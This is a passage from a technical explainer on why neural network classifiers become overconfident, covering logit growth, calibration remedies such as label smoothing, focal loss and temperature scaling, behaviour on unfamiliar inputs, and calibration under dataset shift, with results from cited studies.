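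In a real network, training changes the directions of the logit vectors as well as their lengths, so the gaps between logits on unfamiliar inputs don't all grow by the same factor.

### Test loss rises while test error falls

Growing logits also affect familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections, on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, test loss and test error both dropped. Test loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

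Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

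Their theory predicts this for linear classifiers. If the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss must eventually grow at least as fast as $\log t$. They say the rise doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and recommend monitoring the validation error instead. That is reasonable advice for someone who uses only the predicted class, but the model does get worse for someone who relies on the probabilities. Guo and colleagues describe the network as gaining accuracy at the expense of its probabilities.

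In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and recorded the test loss separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. After epoch 150, the average test loss increased. Misclassified images accounted for all of the increase, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The network was becoming more confident in both its right and its wrong answers, and its ECE rose.

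When logits grow, a few wrong answers can raise the average test loss even if most answers are right. Suppose a two-class network classifies 100 test examples, and the gap is the correct class's logit minus the other's. It gets 95 right with a gap of 5 and five wrong with a gap of $-2$, for an average loss of 0.113. Doubling every logit lowers the loss by less than 0.01 on each right answer but raises it by about 1.9 on each wrong one, so the average rises to 0.201. The error rate is still 5%, but the confidence in the wrong answers rises from 88% to 98%. On the training set, where there are no errors left, doubling the logits would only lower the loss.

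Overconfidence on familiar data therefore depends on how often the network is wrong. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.44% for a 152-layer network on SVHN. The network misclassified only 1.98% of test images, so its near-certainty was almost always justified.

### Depth, width and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied the architecture and training settings to see which were associated with miscalibration. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially as they made ResNets deeper or wider, although these changes can reduce classification error. The five-layer LeNet had an ECE of 4.85%, while the more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. Guo and colleagues argue that a larger network can reduce its training loss further, and that after fitting nearly all the labels it does so by raising its confidence.

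Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues couldn't pinpoint why, and they don't claim that any of these relationships is causal.

They also varied weight decay, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss and therefore $\lambda w$ to its gradient. The pull towards zero strengthens as the weights grow, while the pull of cross-entropy towards larger weights weakens, so the two eventually balance. For a single training point whose gap equals the weight $w$, this happens where

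$$\lambda w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{w}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight stops at 3.36 and the confidence at 96.6%. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, they stop at 7.23 and 99.93%.

Weight decay thus limits how large the logits can grow, but engineers usually choose its strength for accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet's calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well beyond the most accurate setting. But the trend at the time was toward less weight decay, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used a tenth as much as earlier ones. Training with some weight decay also didn't prevent extreme confidence far from the data in Hein and colleagues' four networks.

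### Label smoothing

Stopping early would avoid some of the growth, but Mukhoti and colleagues found that choosing the epoch with the lowest validation ECE gave a significantly higher test error. Another option is to change the labels so that the gradient reaches zero at finite logits. Label smoothing with strength $\alpha$ replaces the 1 for the correct class with $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and each 0 with $\alpha/K$, so the gradient becomes the probability minus this softened label.

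With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the targets are 0.955 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the others. The network matches these targets when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.955/0.005) = 5.25$. If the gap is any larger, the gradient changes sign and training reduces the gap.

Label smoothing can also make a network underconfident, because the target is the same for a clear photograph as for an ambiguous one. Mukhoti and colleagues used a variant that divides $\alpha$ among the wrong classes only. On CIFAR-100, it lowered a 50-layer ResNet's ECE from 17.5% to 7.8%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ECE of a Wide ResNet, which has more filters per layer, from 3.2% to 4.3%. The best temperature for that network was 0.8, so its logits were too small.

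### Focal loss

Focal loss instead reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1 - p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

where $\gamma > 0$ controls the strength of the reduction. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the gradient for the last layer's weights equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

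$$g(p, \gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma p (1-p)^{\gamma - 1} \log p$$

With $\gamma = 3$, this factor is 1.13 at $p = 0.2$, 0.38 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.004 at $p = 0.9$. Compared with cross-entropy, focal loss therefore gives difficult examples slightly larger updates and easy examples far smaller ones. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the norm of the last layer's weights was at first higher with focal loss than with cross-entropy. It became lower between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

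The factor never reaches zero or changes sign for $p < 1$, so without weight decay the logits still grow without limit. When the gap $s$ is large, the gradient shrinks like $e^{-(\gamma+1)s}$ instead of $e^{-s}$. Repeating the earlier calculation then gives a gap of about $\frac{\log t}{\gamma + 1}$, so with $\gamma = 3$ it grows about a quarter as fast. Values of $\gamma$ of 7 or more are impractical because they bring the gradient close to zero at $p$ around 0.5, before the network has learned to classify the example clearly.

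Mukhoti and colleagues' preferred version uses $\gamma = 5$ when $p$ is below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise. It cut the 50-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 17.5% to 4.5% with almost the same test error. But on a two-class movie-review dataset, ECE rose from 7.4% to 9.2%, and the best temperature was 0.7, which again indicates underconfidence.

### Logit normalisation

Logit normalisation removes the length of the logit vector from the loss, by dividing the logits by it before the softmax:

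$$L_{\text{norm}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y / (\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j / (\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a fixed positive constant. This amounts to temperature scaling during training, with a separate temperature $\tau \lVert z \rVert$ for each input. Lengthening the logit vector without changing its direction leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the vector. Training can therefore lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction.

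The constant $\tau$ limits the confidence possible with normalised logits. The logit vector has length $1/\tau$, so the correct logit can exceed all the others by at most $\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the highest possible confidence is 24% for $\tau = 1$ and 99.98% for $\tau = 0.1$. A useful classifier needs a small $\tau$, which again allows near-certain predictions.

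If engineers keep the division at prediction time, scaling up an input no longer has to drive the network's confidence to 100%. The confidence levels off as the direction of the logit vector settles, but it may do so at a high value because the loss constrains that direction only for training examples.

### Anchoring to an early stage of training

Label smoothing softens every example's target by the same amount, whereas Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, derive a separate soft target for each example from an earlier stage of training. They studied two image classifiers and the language model Llama3-8B, which they fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. In all three, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the minimum came at epoch 60. The network later gave images it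 had been uncertain about at that stage nearly the same confidence as clear ones.

Their method trains with cross-entropy up to an epoch chosen on validation data and freezes a copy of the network. For each training example, the copy supplies two sets of probabilities. One is its ordinary prediction $p^{\text{early}}$. The other, $q$, comes from comparing the example's internal features with an average for each class. Training then minimises cross-entropy plus two penalties, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for departing from these probabilities. The gradient with respect to the logits is

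$$(p - y) + \alpha\,(p - p^{\text{early}}) + \beta\,(p - q)$$

where $y$ is the label vector. It reaches zero when $p$ equals the weighted average $(y + \alpha p^{\text{early}} + \beta q)/(1 + \alpha + \beta)$. With both weights at 0.2, within the recommended range, an image whose correct class had a probability of 0.6 in both early sets gets a target of 0.89. One with 0.99 in both gets 0.997.

On CIFAR-10, this method cut the ResNet's ECE from 3.36% to 0.54%, with accuracy unchanged at about 94.6%. Focal loss reached 1.81%. Label smoothing gave 3.74%, slightly worse than cross-entropy, although Mukhoti and colleagues had found an improvement with the same architecture and dataset. For Llama3-8B on the harder set of science questions, ECE fell from 17.2% to 3.6%, while accuracy dropped from 81.3% to 80.9%. Using a frozen copy from late in training worked much less well, which supports the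 idea that the early predictions contain useful information about uncertainty.

### Lower confidence without knowledge of where the data end

Shrinking all the logits lowers confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a two-class network's logits differ by 4 on a familiar image and by 6 on an unfamiliar one. Halving the logits reduces the confidences from 98.2% and 99.8% to 88.1% and 95.3%. The unfamiliar image still has the higher confidence, so no confidence threshold can reject it and accept the familiar one.

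*Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) reports that temperature scaling significantly increased the entropy of predictions on out-of-distribution inputs, making them less confident. But Mukhoti and colleagues found that it did not help a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN house numbers. With entropy as the score, the AUROC fell from 61.7% to 59.7%.

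Changing the training loss can have a larger effect, because it also changes the features that the network learns. For the same task, Mukhoti and colleagues measured the following values before any temperature scaling:

| Training loss | ResNet: ECE | ResNet: AUROC | Wide ResNet: ECE | Wide ResNet: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.4% | 61.7% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Label smoothing | 2.1% | 68.7% | 4.3% | 84.6% |
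| Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ | 1.6% | 96.7% | 1.7% | 98.2% |

Focal loss greatly improved the ResNet's ability to separate the two datasets, but the Wide ResNet already separated them well with plain cross-entropy. The two cross-entropy networks had similar calibration errors but very different AUROCs, so good calibration on familiar images does not reliably predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Label smoothing improved the separation in one architecture and worsened it in the other.

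Xie and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their method removed more than four fifths of the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-10, but raised AUROC by an average of only 1.31 percentage points across four pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets. The early network can indicate which training images are ambiguous, but it has no examples from outside the training data, so it provides no target for an airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier.

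## When unfamiliar inputs lower confidence instead of raising it

Larger logits raise confidence on any input, but familiar and unfamiliar inputs usually produce logits of different sizes. On common image datasets, networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar datasets with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, depending on the datasets and the architecture. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points to the AUROC.

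Lower confidence can still be high, as it was when Hendrycks and Gimpel gave noise to their digit classifier.

### The optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose a general pattern behind this. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's output tends to move towards a constant, and this constant is often close to the best output the network could give without seeing the input. They call that best output the optimal constant solution (OCS):

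$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

The inputs don't appear in the formula, so the OCS depends only on the training labels and the loss. With cross-entropy, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If 50% of the training photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 20% birds, always predicting these shares gives an average loss of 1.030. Any other fixed prediction has a higher loss, such as 1.099 for equal probabilities.

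When all $K$ classes are equally common, the OCS gives each a probability of $1/K$, which is the best output for an input that belongs to none of them. But when one class is much more common than the others, the OCS gives that class a high probability. If 95% of the training scans show healthy patients, a network that falls back on the OCS will classify a meaningless scan as healthy with 95% confidence.

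For a network trained to predict numbers using squared error, the OCS is the average training label. Some networks instead predict the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and train on the negative log-likelihood of the labels under it. Their OCS is the mean and standard deviation of the training labels, so it usually expresses much more uncertainty than a prediction for a single familiar input.

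### Measuring the drift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets with these three losses, using convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for text. The test data included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, blurred faces, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, skin images from other countries, and Amazon reviews by other users. For two datasets, the test images came from new subclasses of the training classes.

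"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The score was the average probability that this classifier gave to the right source, which is 0.5 if the two sets look identical and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable. As the test sets became easier to distinguish from the training data, the original network's predictions got closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. The trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and types of shift.

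Gaussian networks predicted a higher variance on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images, as the OCS hypothesis implies. A simpler explanation, that all of a network's outputs shrink on unfamiliar inputs, would also account for a classifier's lower confidence, but it implies that the predicted variance would fall.

The distances are averages over whole test sets, so a network can still be highly confident on an individual input. Most of the inputs also belonged to familiar classes, and a network does not stay calibrated if its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would bring the predictions closer to the OCS even without a shift.

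Since the OCS depends on the loss, engineers can partly choose the output a network reverts to. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so a network that reverts to these averages abstains. On four image datasets, the reward networks abstained more often as the shift grew, while an ordinary classifier never abstained and its average reward fell further behind. That classifier had no confidence threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting rewards works better than rejecting low-confidence answers.

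### Why the constants take over

A layer multiplies the features $\phi(x)$ from the previous layer by a weight matrix $W$ and adds constants $b$, known as biases. In the last layer, this gives the logits:

$$z = W\phi(x) + b$$

Only the first term depends on the input. If it shrinks, the logits approach $b$. Take the classifier for cats, dogs and birds, and suppose its biases are the logarithms of the class shares, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. For a clear photograph of a cat, let $W\phi(x)$ be 6, 0 and −1. Shrinking this term without changing the biases has the following effect:

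| Size of $W\phi(x)$ | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Half | 96.0% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| One tenth | 65.4% | 21.6% | 13.0% |
| Zero | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The last row is the OCS. Halving the features lowers confidence by less than four points, so the network can remain nearly certain even after a large loss of features.

Kang and colleagues looked for this mechanism in a four-layer network trained on MNIST and a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In the later layers, $W\phi(x)$ shrank as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, and the effect grew from layer to layer. The features of these images also matched the weights less well. For example, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) outputs 5 for the features (3, 4, 0) but 0 for (0, 0, 5), although both feature vectors have length 5. When they set the input-dependent part of a late layer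 to zero, the remaining constants produced an output close to the OCS. They found similar trends in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

Kang and colleagues also analysed ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. When these networks are deep and wide, training favours weight matrices that respond strongly to almost only one direction in the feature space. If an input's features have little component in that direction at any layer, the final output is small. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that this happens with unfamiliar inputs, because training never optimises the network for them. When they add a bias to the last layer, the bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It approximates the OCS if these examples have the same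 mix of classes as the whole training set.

### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that classifiers detect new kinds of objects mainly by the absence of familiar features, and much less by the presence of new ones. In a network they trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those six classes activated about ten features above a fixed threshold, while images from the other four classes activated about six.

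In another experiment, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains. To identify the features that respond to the object itself, they blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. They then gave the network 857 photographs of new kinds of object, such as cats and buses. The lowest top logit among these photographs was about 7.5 below the usual level for the predicted class. Features that normally respond to the object and support that class accounted for 6.2 of the difference. Across all the photographs, such features explained nearly all the variation in the top logit.

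Other studies found shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that training makes hidden features longer for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, even when weight decay shortens them overall. In *T2FNorm* (2023), the average length was 0.9 to 1 for familiar images and 0.15 for unfamiliar ones. That network was trained with a special feature normalisation, so the gap may be larger than in an ordinary network. Huang, Li and colleagues observed in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) that the features of unfamiliar inputs cluster around a common point, provided the inputs are limited in size.

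### Unusual combinations of features

The length of the feature vector is only part of the explanation. Pearce and colleagues also consider its direction. If the last layer has no biases and $w_k$ is its weight vector for class $k$, then

$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the weights and the features. A shorter $\phi(x)$ has the same effect as a higher temperature. The direction determines how strongly the features favour one class over the others.

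Pearce and colleagues found that the last-layer weight vectors in trained networks had similar lengths, pointed in roughly evenly spaced directions and came with small biases. With three classes, the vectors would be about 120 degrees apart. This arrangement leaves a large region between the classes where confidence is low. To test whether the arrangement matters, the researchers trained networks on three digits with the last layer's weights fixed in different arrangements. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only evenly spaced or freely trained weights gave a high AUROC for separating the digits from pictures of clothing.

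They summarise both effects in a simplified formula. Assume that the weight vectors have length 1 and are evenly spaced, and that the features are equally far in angle from every class except the predicted one. The confidence is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left(-\lVert \phi(x) \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right)}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle for the predicted class. With ten classes, a feature length of 10 and $\cos\theta = 1$, the confidence is 99.99%. Halving only the length gives 96.6%, halving only the cosine gives 98.0%, and halving both gives 70.2%.

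Pearce and colleagues tested this filtering on a much wider range of inputs than a few image datasets. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them and gave it $2^{27}$ random patterns, about 134 million. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but contained shapes that resembled the digits.

### Results in larger models

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 ImageNet models, including large vision transformers. For each model, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average over five unfamiliar datasets, the same threshold accepted 52.7% of images, with a range from 27.0% to 72.0% across models. If confidence did not depend on familiarity, it would have accepted 95%. Confidence therefore tends to fall on unfamiliar images in these models, but about half still pass. Some of the unfamiliar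 datasets contain a few ImageNet objects by mistake, which inflates the rates, but on a dataset without such mistakes, the model with the lowest average rate still accepted 29.0%.

Models pre-trained on a larger image collection often had lower rates. The rate for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional architecture, was 41.7% with this pre-training and 61.4% without it. The larger collection may have included some of the supposedly unfamiliar categories.

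Müller and Hein dispute that unfamiliar images generally have shorter feature vectors. In the models they examined, natural images of new categories tended to have longer vectors than ImageNet images, while noise and plain-coloured images often had short ones. They point out that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

Confidence can fall even as features get longer if the features point in an unusual direction. In Pearce and colleagues' formula, raising the length from 10 to 12 while lowering the cosine from 1 to 0.2 reduces confidence from 99.99% to 82%. Kang and colleagues' mechanism also allows for this, because it concerns the size of $W\phi(x)$, which can be small even when $\phi(x)$ is long. For large models, a poor match between features and weights is therefore a more plausible general explanation for lower confidence than short features.

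*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It reports that ImageNet models, when shown microscopy images and rangoli (decorative floor patterns from South Asia), spread the images of each concept over many unrelated labels. Models that gave many classes nearly equal probabilities would produce this result, because tiny differences would decide the top class, but so would models that confidently chose wrong labels.

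### Where confidence stays high

The drift occurs only when unfamiliar inputs fail to activate the learned features, but some unfamiliar inputs activate them strongly. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories so similar to the training categories that a network confidently mistakes them for the training categories. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, the unfamiliar photographs that looked least novel activated the object features more strongly than the average familiar photograph did.

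Pearce and colleagues estimated how much this overlap matters. They trained 18-layer ResNets on five small image datasets and tested each network on the other four. With entropy as the score, the average AUROC was 88.4%, which is 11.6 points short of perfect. A score based on how common an input's final features were in the training data recovered 4.2 of these points. The researchers attribute those 4.2 points to inputs with unusual features that received softmax confidence as high as familiar inputs did, and the other 7.4 to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of the training images. This split assumes their statistical model of the training features was accurate, because any error in it would count as overlap.

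An adversary can also choose inputs that activate the features. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to make a classifier fail, the features became larger in every layer, and the predictions moved further from the optimal constant solution (OCS) than for ordinary digits. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images are similar, because the search that produced them directly rewarded high confidence.

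Even random corruption can make a network's features larger. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a person's age from a face photograph. Blurring the photograph moved the predictions towards the OCS, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away from it and raised the predicted age. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

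### How the drift fits with the ReLU theorem

The theorem and the drift concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues multiplied one input by ever larger numbers. Kang and colleagues compared different inputs of ordinary size, and their theoretical analysis limits the length of the input vector. A ReLU network can therefore be cautious about an unfamiliar photograph and still approach certainty as the photograph's pixel values are multiplied by ever larger numbers.

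In the numerical example above, suppose an unfamiliar photograph reduces $W\phi(x)$ to one tenth of its usual size, so the confidence is 65.4%. If the earlier layers have no biases, multiplying the pixel values by 20 also multiplies $W\phi(x)$ by 20, which makes it twice its usual size and raises the confidence to 99.9996%. Weak features make the logit slopes smaller, so the input has to be scaled up further before the network becomes nearly certain, but the confidence still approaches 100% unless the largest slopes are exactly equal.

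Pearce and colleagues argue that pictures of two-dimensional data have misled researchers about how networks treat unfamiliar images. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make a point unfamiliar is to move it far from the origin, which is the case the theorem covers. A small network with two inputs also has few distinctive features to learn, so an unfamiliar point is unlikely to lack them. Photographs have limited pixel values, which limits how far they can be from the origin, and an unfamiliar one usually differs from the training data in its content.

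Limits on the input do not guarantee low confidence, however. Hein and colleagues found that confidence could still be high on noise images projected back to valid pixel values. Some inputs also have no natural maximum, such as time in Hoffmann and Klein's Alzheimer's model, and these can grow in ordinary use as the theorem describes.

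## How calibration degrades as test data shift

A network can be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones and still be more overconfident, because its accuracy may fall further than its confidence. This commonly happens when the inputs belong to classes the network was trained on but come from another camera, hospital or region.

### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

ECE averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy over bins. If a network is overconfident in every bin, each gap equals confidence minus accuracy, so the absolute value signs can go:

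$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \overline{\text{conf}} - \overline{\text{acc}}$$

The bars stand for averages over all $n$ predictions. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on clean data with an average confidence of 96%, so its ECE is 1%. On shifted data, its accuracy drops 25 points to 70%, but its average confidence drops only 8 points to 88%, so its ECE rises to 18%. If the network were underconfident in some bins, the ECE would be larger than the difference between the two averages.

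Temperature scaling fitted on clean data corrects little of this error. In a simplified example with two classes and the same confidence for every prediction on a given dataset, the 96% confidence on clean data corresponds to a logit gap of 3.18, and a temperature of 1.08 lowers it to the correct 95%. On the shifted data, the same temperature lowers the confidence only from 88% to 86.4%, which leaves an ECE of 16.4%. Correcting the confidence on those data requires a temperature of 2.35, which would lower the confidence on the clean data to 79.4%, far below the accuracy of 95%.

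Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on shifted data. If a network is slightly underconfident on clean data, the fitted temperature is below 1, which also raises confidence on shifted inputs.

### Corruptions of increasing severity

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They rotated and translated MNIST digits and applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of severity, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. They also used newsgroup posts and Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertisements labeled by whether the user clicked. They shifted the Criteo data by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

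The comparison included a plain network, temperature scaling, and ensembles of ten separately trained networks. It also included dropout, which averages many predictions, each made with some units randomly switched off, and variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight. Two more versions applied dropout or variational inference to the last layer only.

Under every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption became more severe. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the corrupted versions of each dataset.

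| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Criteo: median | Criteo: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 14.1% |

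On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the plain network's median expected calibration error (ECE) by about three fifths, but its upper-quartile ECE by less than two fifths. So it still helped on badly corrupted photographs but left a large error. On Criteo, it made calibration worse.

On CIFAR-10, the Brier score gave a similar ranking. Its median was 0.425 for the plain network, 0.392 with temperature scaling, 0.349 with dropout and 0.299 for the ensemble. These scores sum the squared differences over the classes instead of averaging them. On ImageNet, dropout had the worst median Brier score of the four but the second-lowest median ECE. The two measures can disagree because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. One component of the Brier score measures calibration alone, and on Criteo it accounted for most of the deterioration.

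Ensembles performed best on most measures. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones on heavily shifted CIFAR-10 images, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more weights. On Criteo, however, ensembles had the best Brier score for most levels of shift, but dropout did better once more than 60% of the entries were random. On MNIST, variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet. The last-layer versions did worse than the plain network on shifted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs.

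In a further test, the researchers trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of these and 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct. Much of this error is unavoidable, since any prediction for an unfamiliar class is wrong.

### Newer architectures and larger models

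The networks in that comparison were mostly convolutional, and the researchers trained them only on the dataset in question. Two years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, including vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, an architecture that uses neither convolutions nor attention. ECE still rose as ImageNet photographs became more corrupted, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. The researchers concluded that for some recent families, the loss of accuracy probably mattered more in practice than the loss of calibration.

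More pre-training data did not explain the difference. After temperature scaling, one ResNet's ECE on clean ImageNet photographs was 1.85% when the network was pre-trained on 1.3 million images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. The researchers suspect that architecture is a major factor.

Larger models in most families had slightly higher ECE on clean photographs, consistent with Guo and colleagues' findings. Under heavy corruption, the trend reversed for most families, and the larger models were better calibrated. When Roschewitz and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on other tasks, they found no such reversal, and calibration tended to get worse as models grew. Size alone therefore does not reliably protect against shift. The results could differ because many of the models in the earlier comparison had been pre-trained on large image collections.

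The two comparisons varied different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether good calibration on clean data carries over to shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty with the same architecture and found that good calibration usually did not carry over. The later study compared architectures and found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet were also the best on several shifted datasets. Temperature scaling can improve calibration on clean data without changing anything the network has learned, whereas a better architecture may also learn features that remain useful on shifted data.

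Part of a measured rise in ECE can be a statistical artefact. When a bin holds few predictions, its observed accuracy differs from the true accuracy by chance, and this difference adds to the ECE. If a shift lowered both confidence and accuracy from 95% to 70%, a perfectly calibrated network with ten predictions in each bin would have its ECE rise from about 6% to about 11%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* shows that changing the number of bins can reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration. With 1,000 predictions per bin, chance adds only about 1% to the ECE at 70% confidence, so it cannot explain the large increases in the table above.

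### Natural shifts

Artificial blur and noise may not represent the changes that a classifier meets in use. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore tested calibration on eight tasks where the shift comes from real differences between sets of images:

| Task | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | One type of scanner image | Other scanners and another image type |
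| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | One collection | A second collection, with other scanners and patients |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | United States | India and France |
| Stained tissue samples | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| Wildlife photographs | 182 | One set of locations | Other locations |
| Living things (Living17) | 17 | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups |
| Objects and living things (Entity30) | 30 | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups |
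| Everyday objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |

In several of these tasks, both the appearance of the images and the share of images in each class change.

The researchers trained 420 models. Some used one of six architectures and started from random weights, while others started from foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of data. The researchers used five training losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss, entropy regularisation, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. Entropy regularisation discourages high confidence by lowering the loss when a prediction spreads its probability more evenly. They then compared ten methods of correcting the probabilities after training.

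Without correcting the probabilities after training, the combined loss gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither label smoothing nor entropy regularisation alone did as well consistently. With the correction, however, no loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, so an engineer who plans to apply one has little reason to change the loss to improve calibration.

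Starting from a foundation model helped much more reliably. Fine-tuned foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. Size does not explain their advantage, because a vision transformer with the same architecture was worse calibrated when trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models were also more accurate under shift, so their confidence had to fall less to match their accuracy.

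### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

The most effective correction for a single network was to include a few images unrelated to the task when fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, such as fabric or stone, to the calibration set, about one for every ten familiar images. They labelled each texture with equal probability for every class, then chose the temperature that minimised cross-entropy on the combined set.

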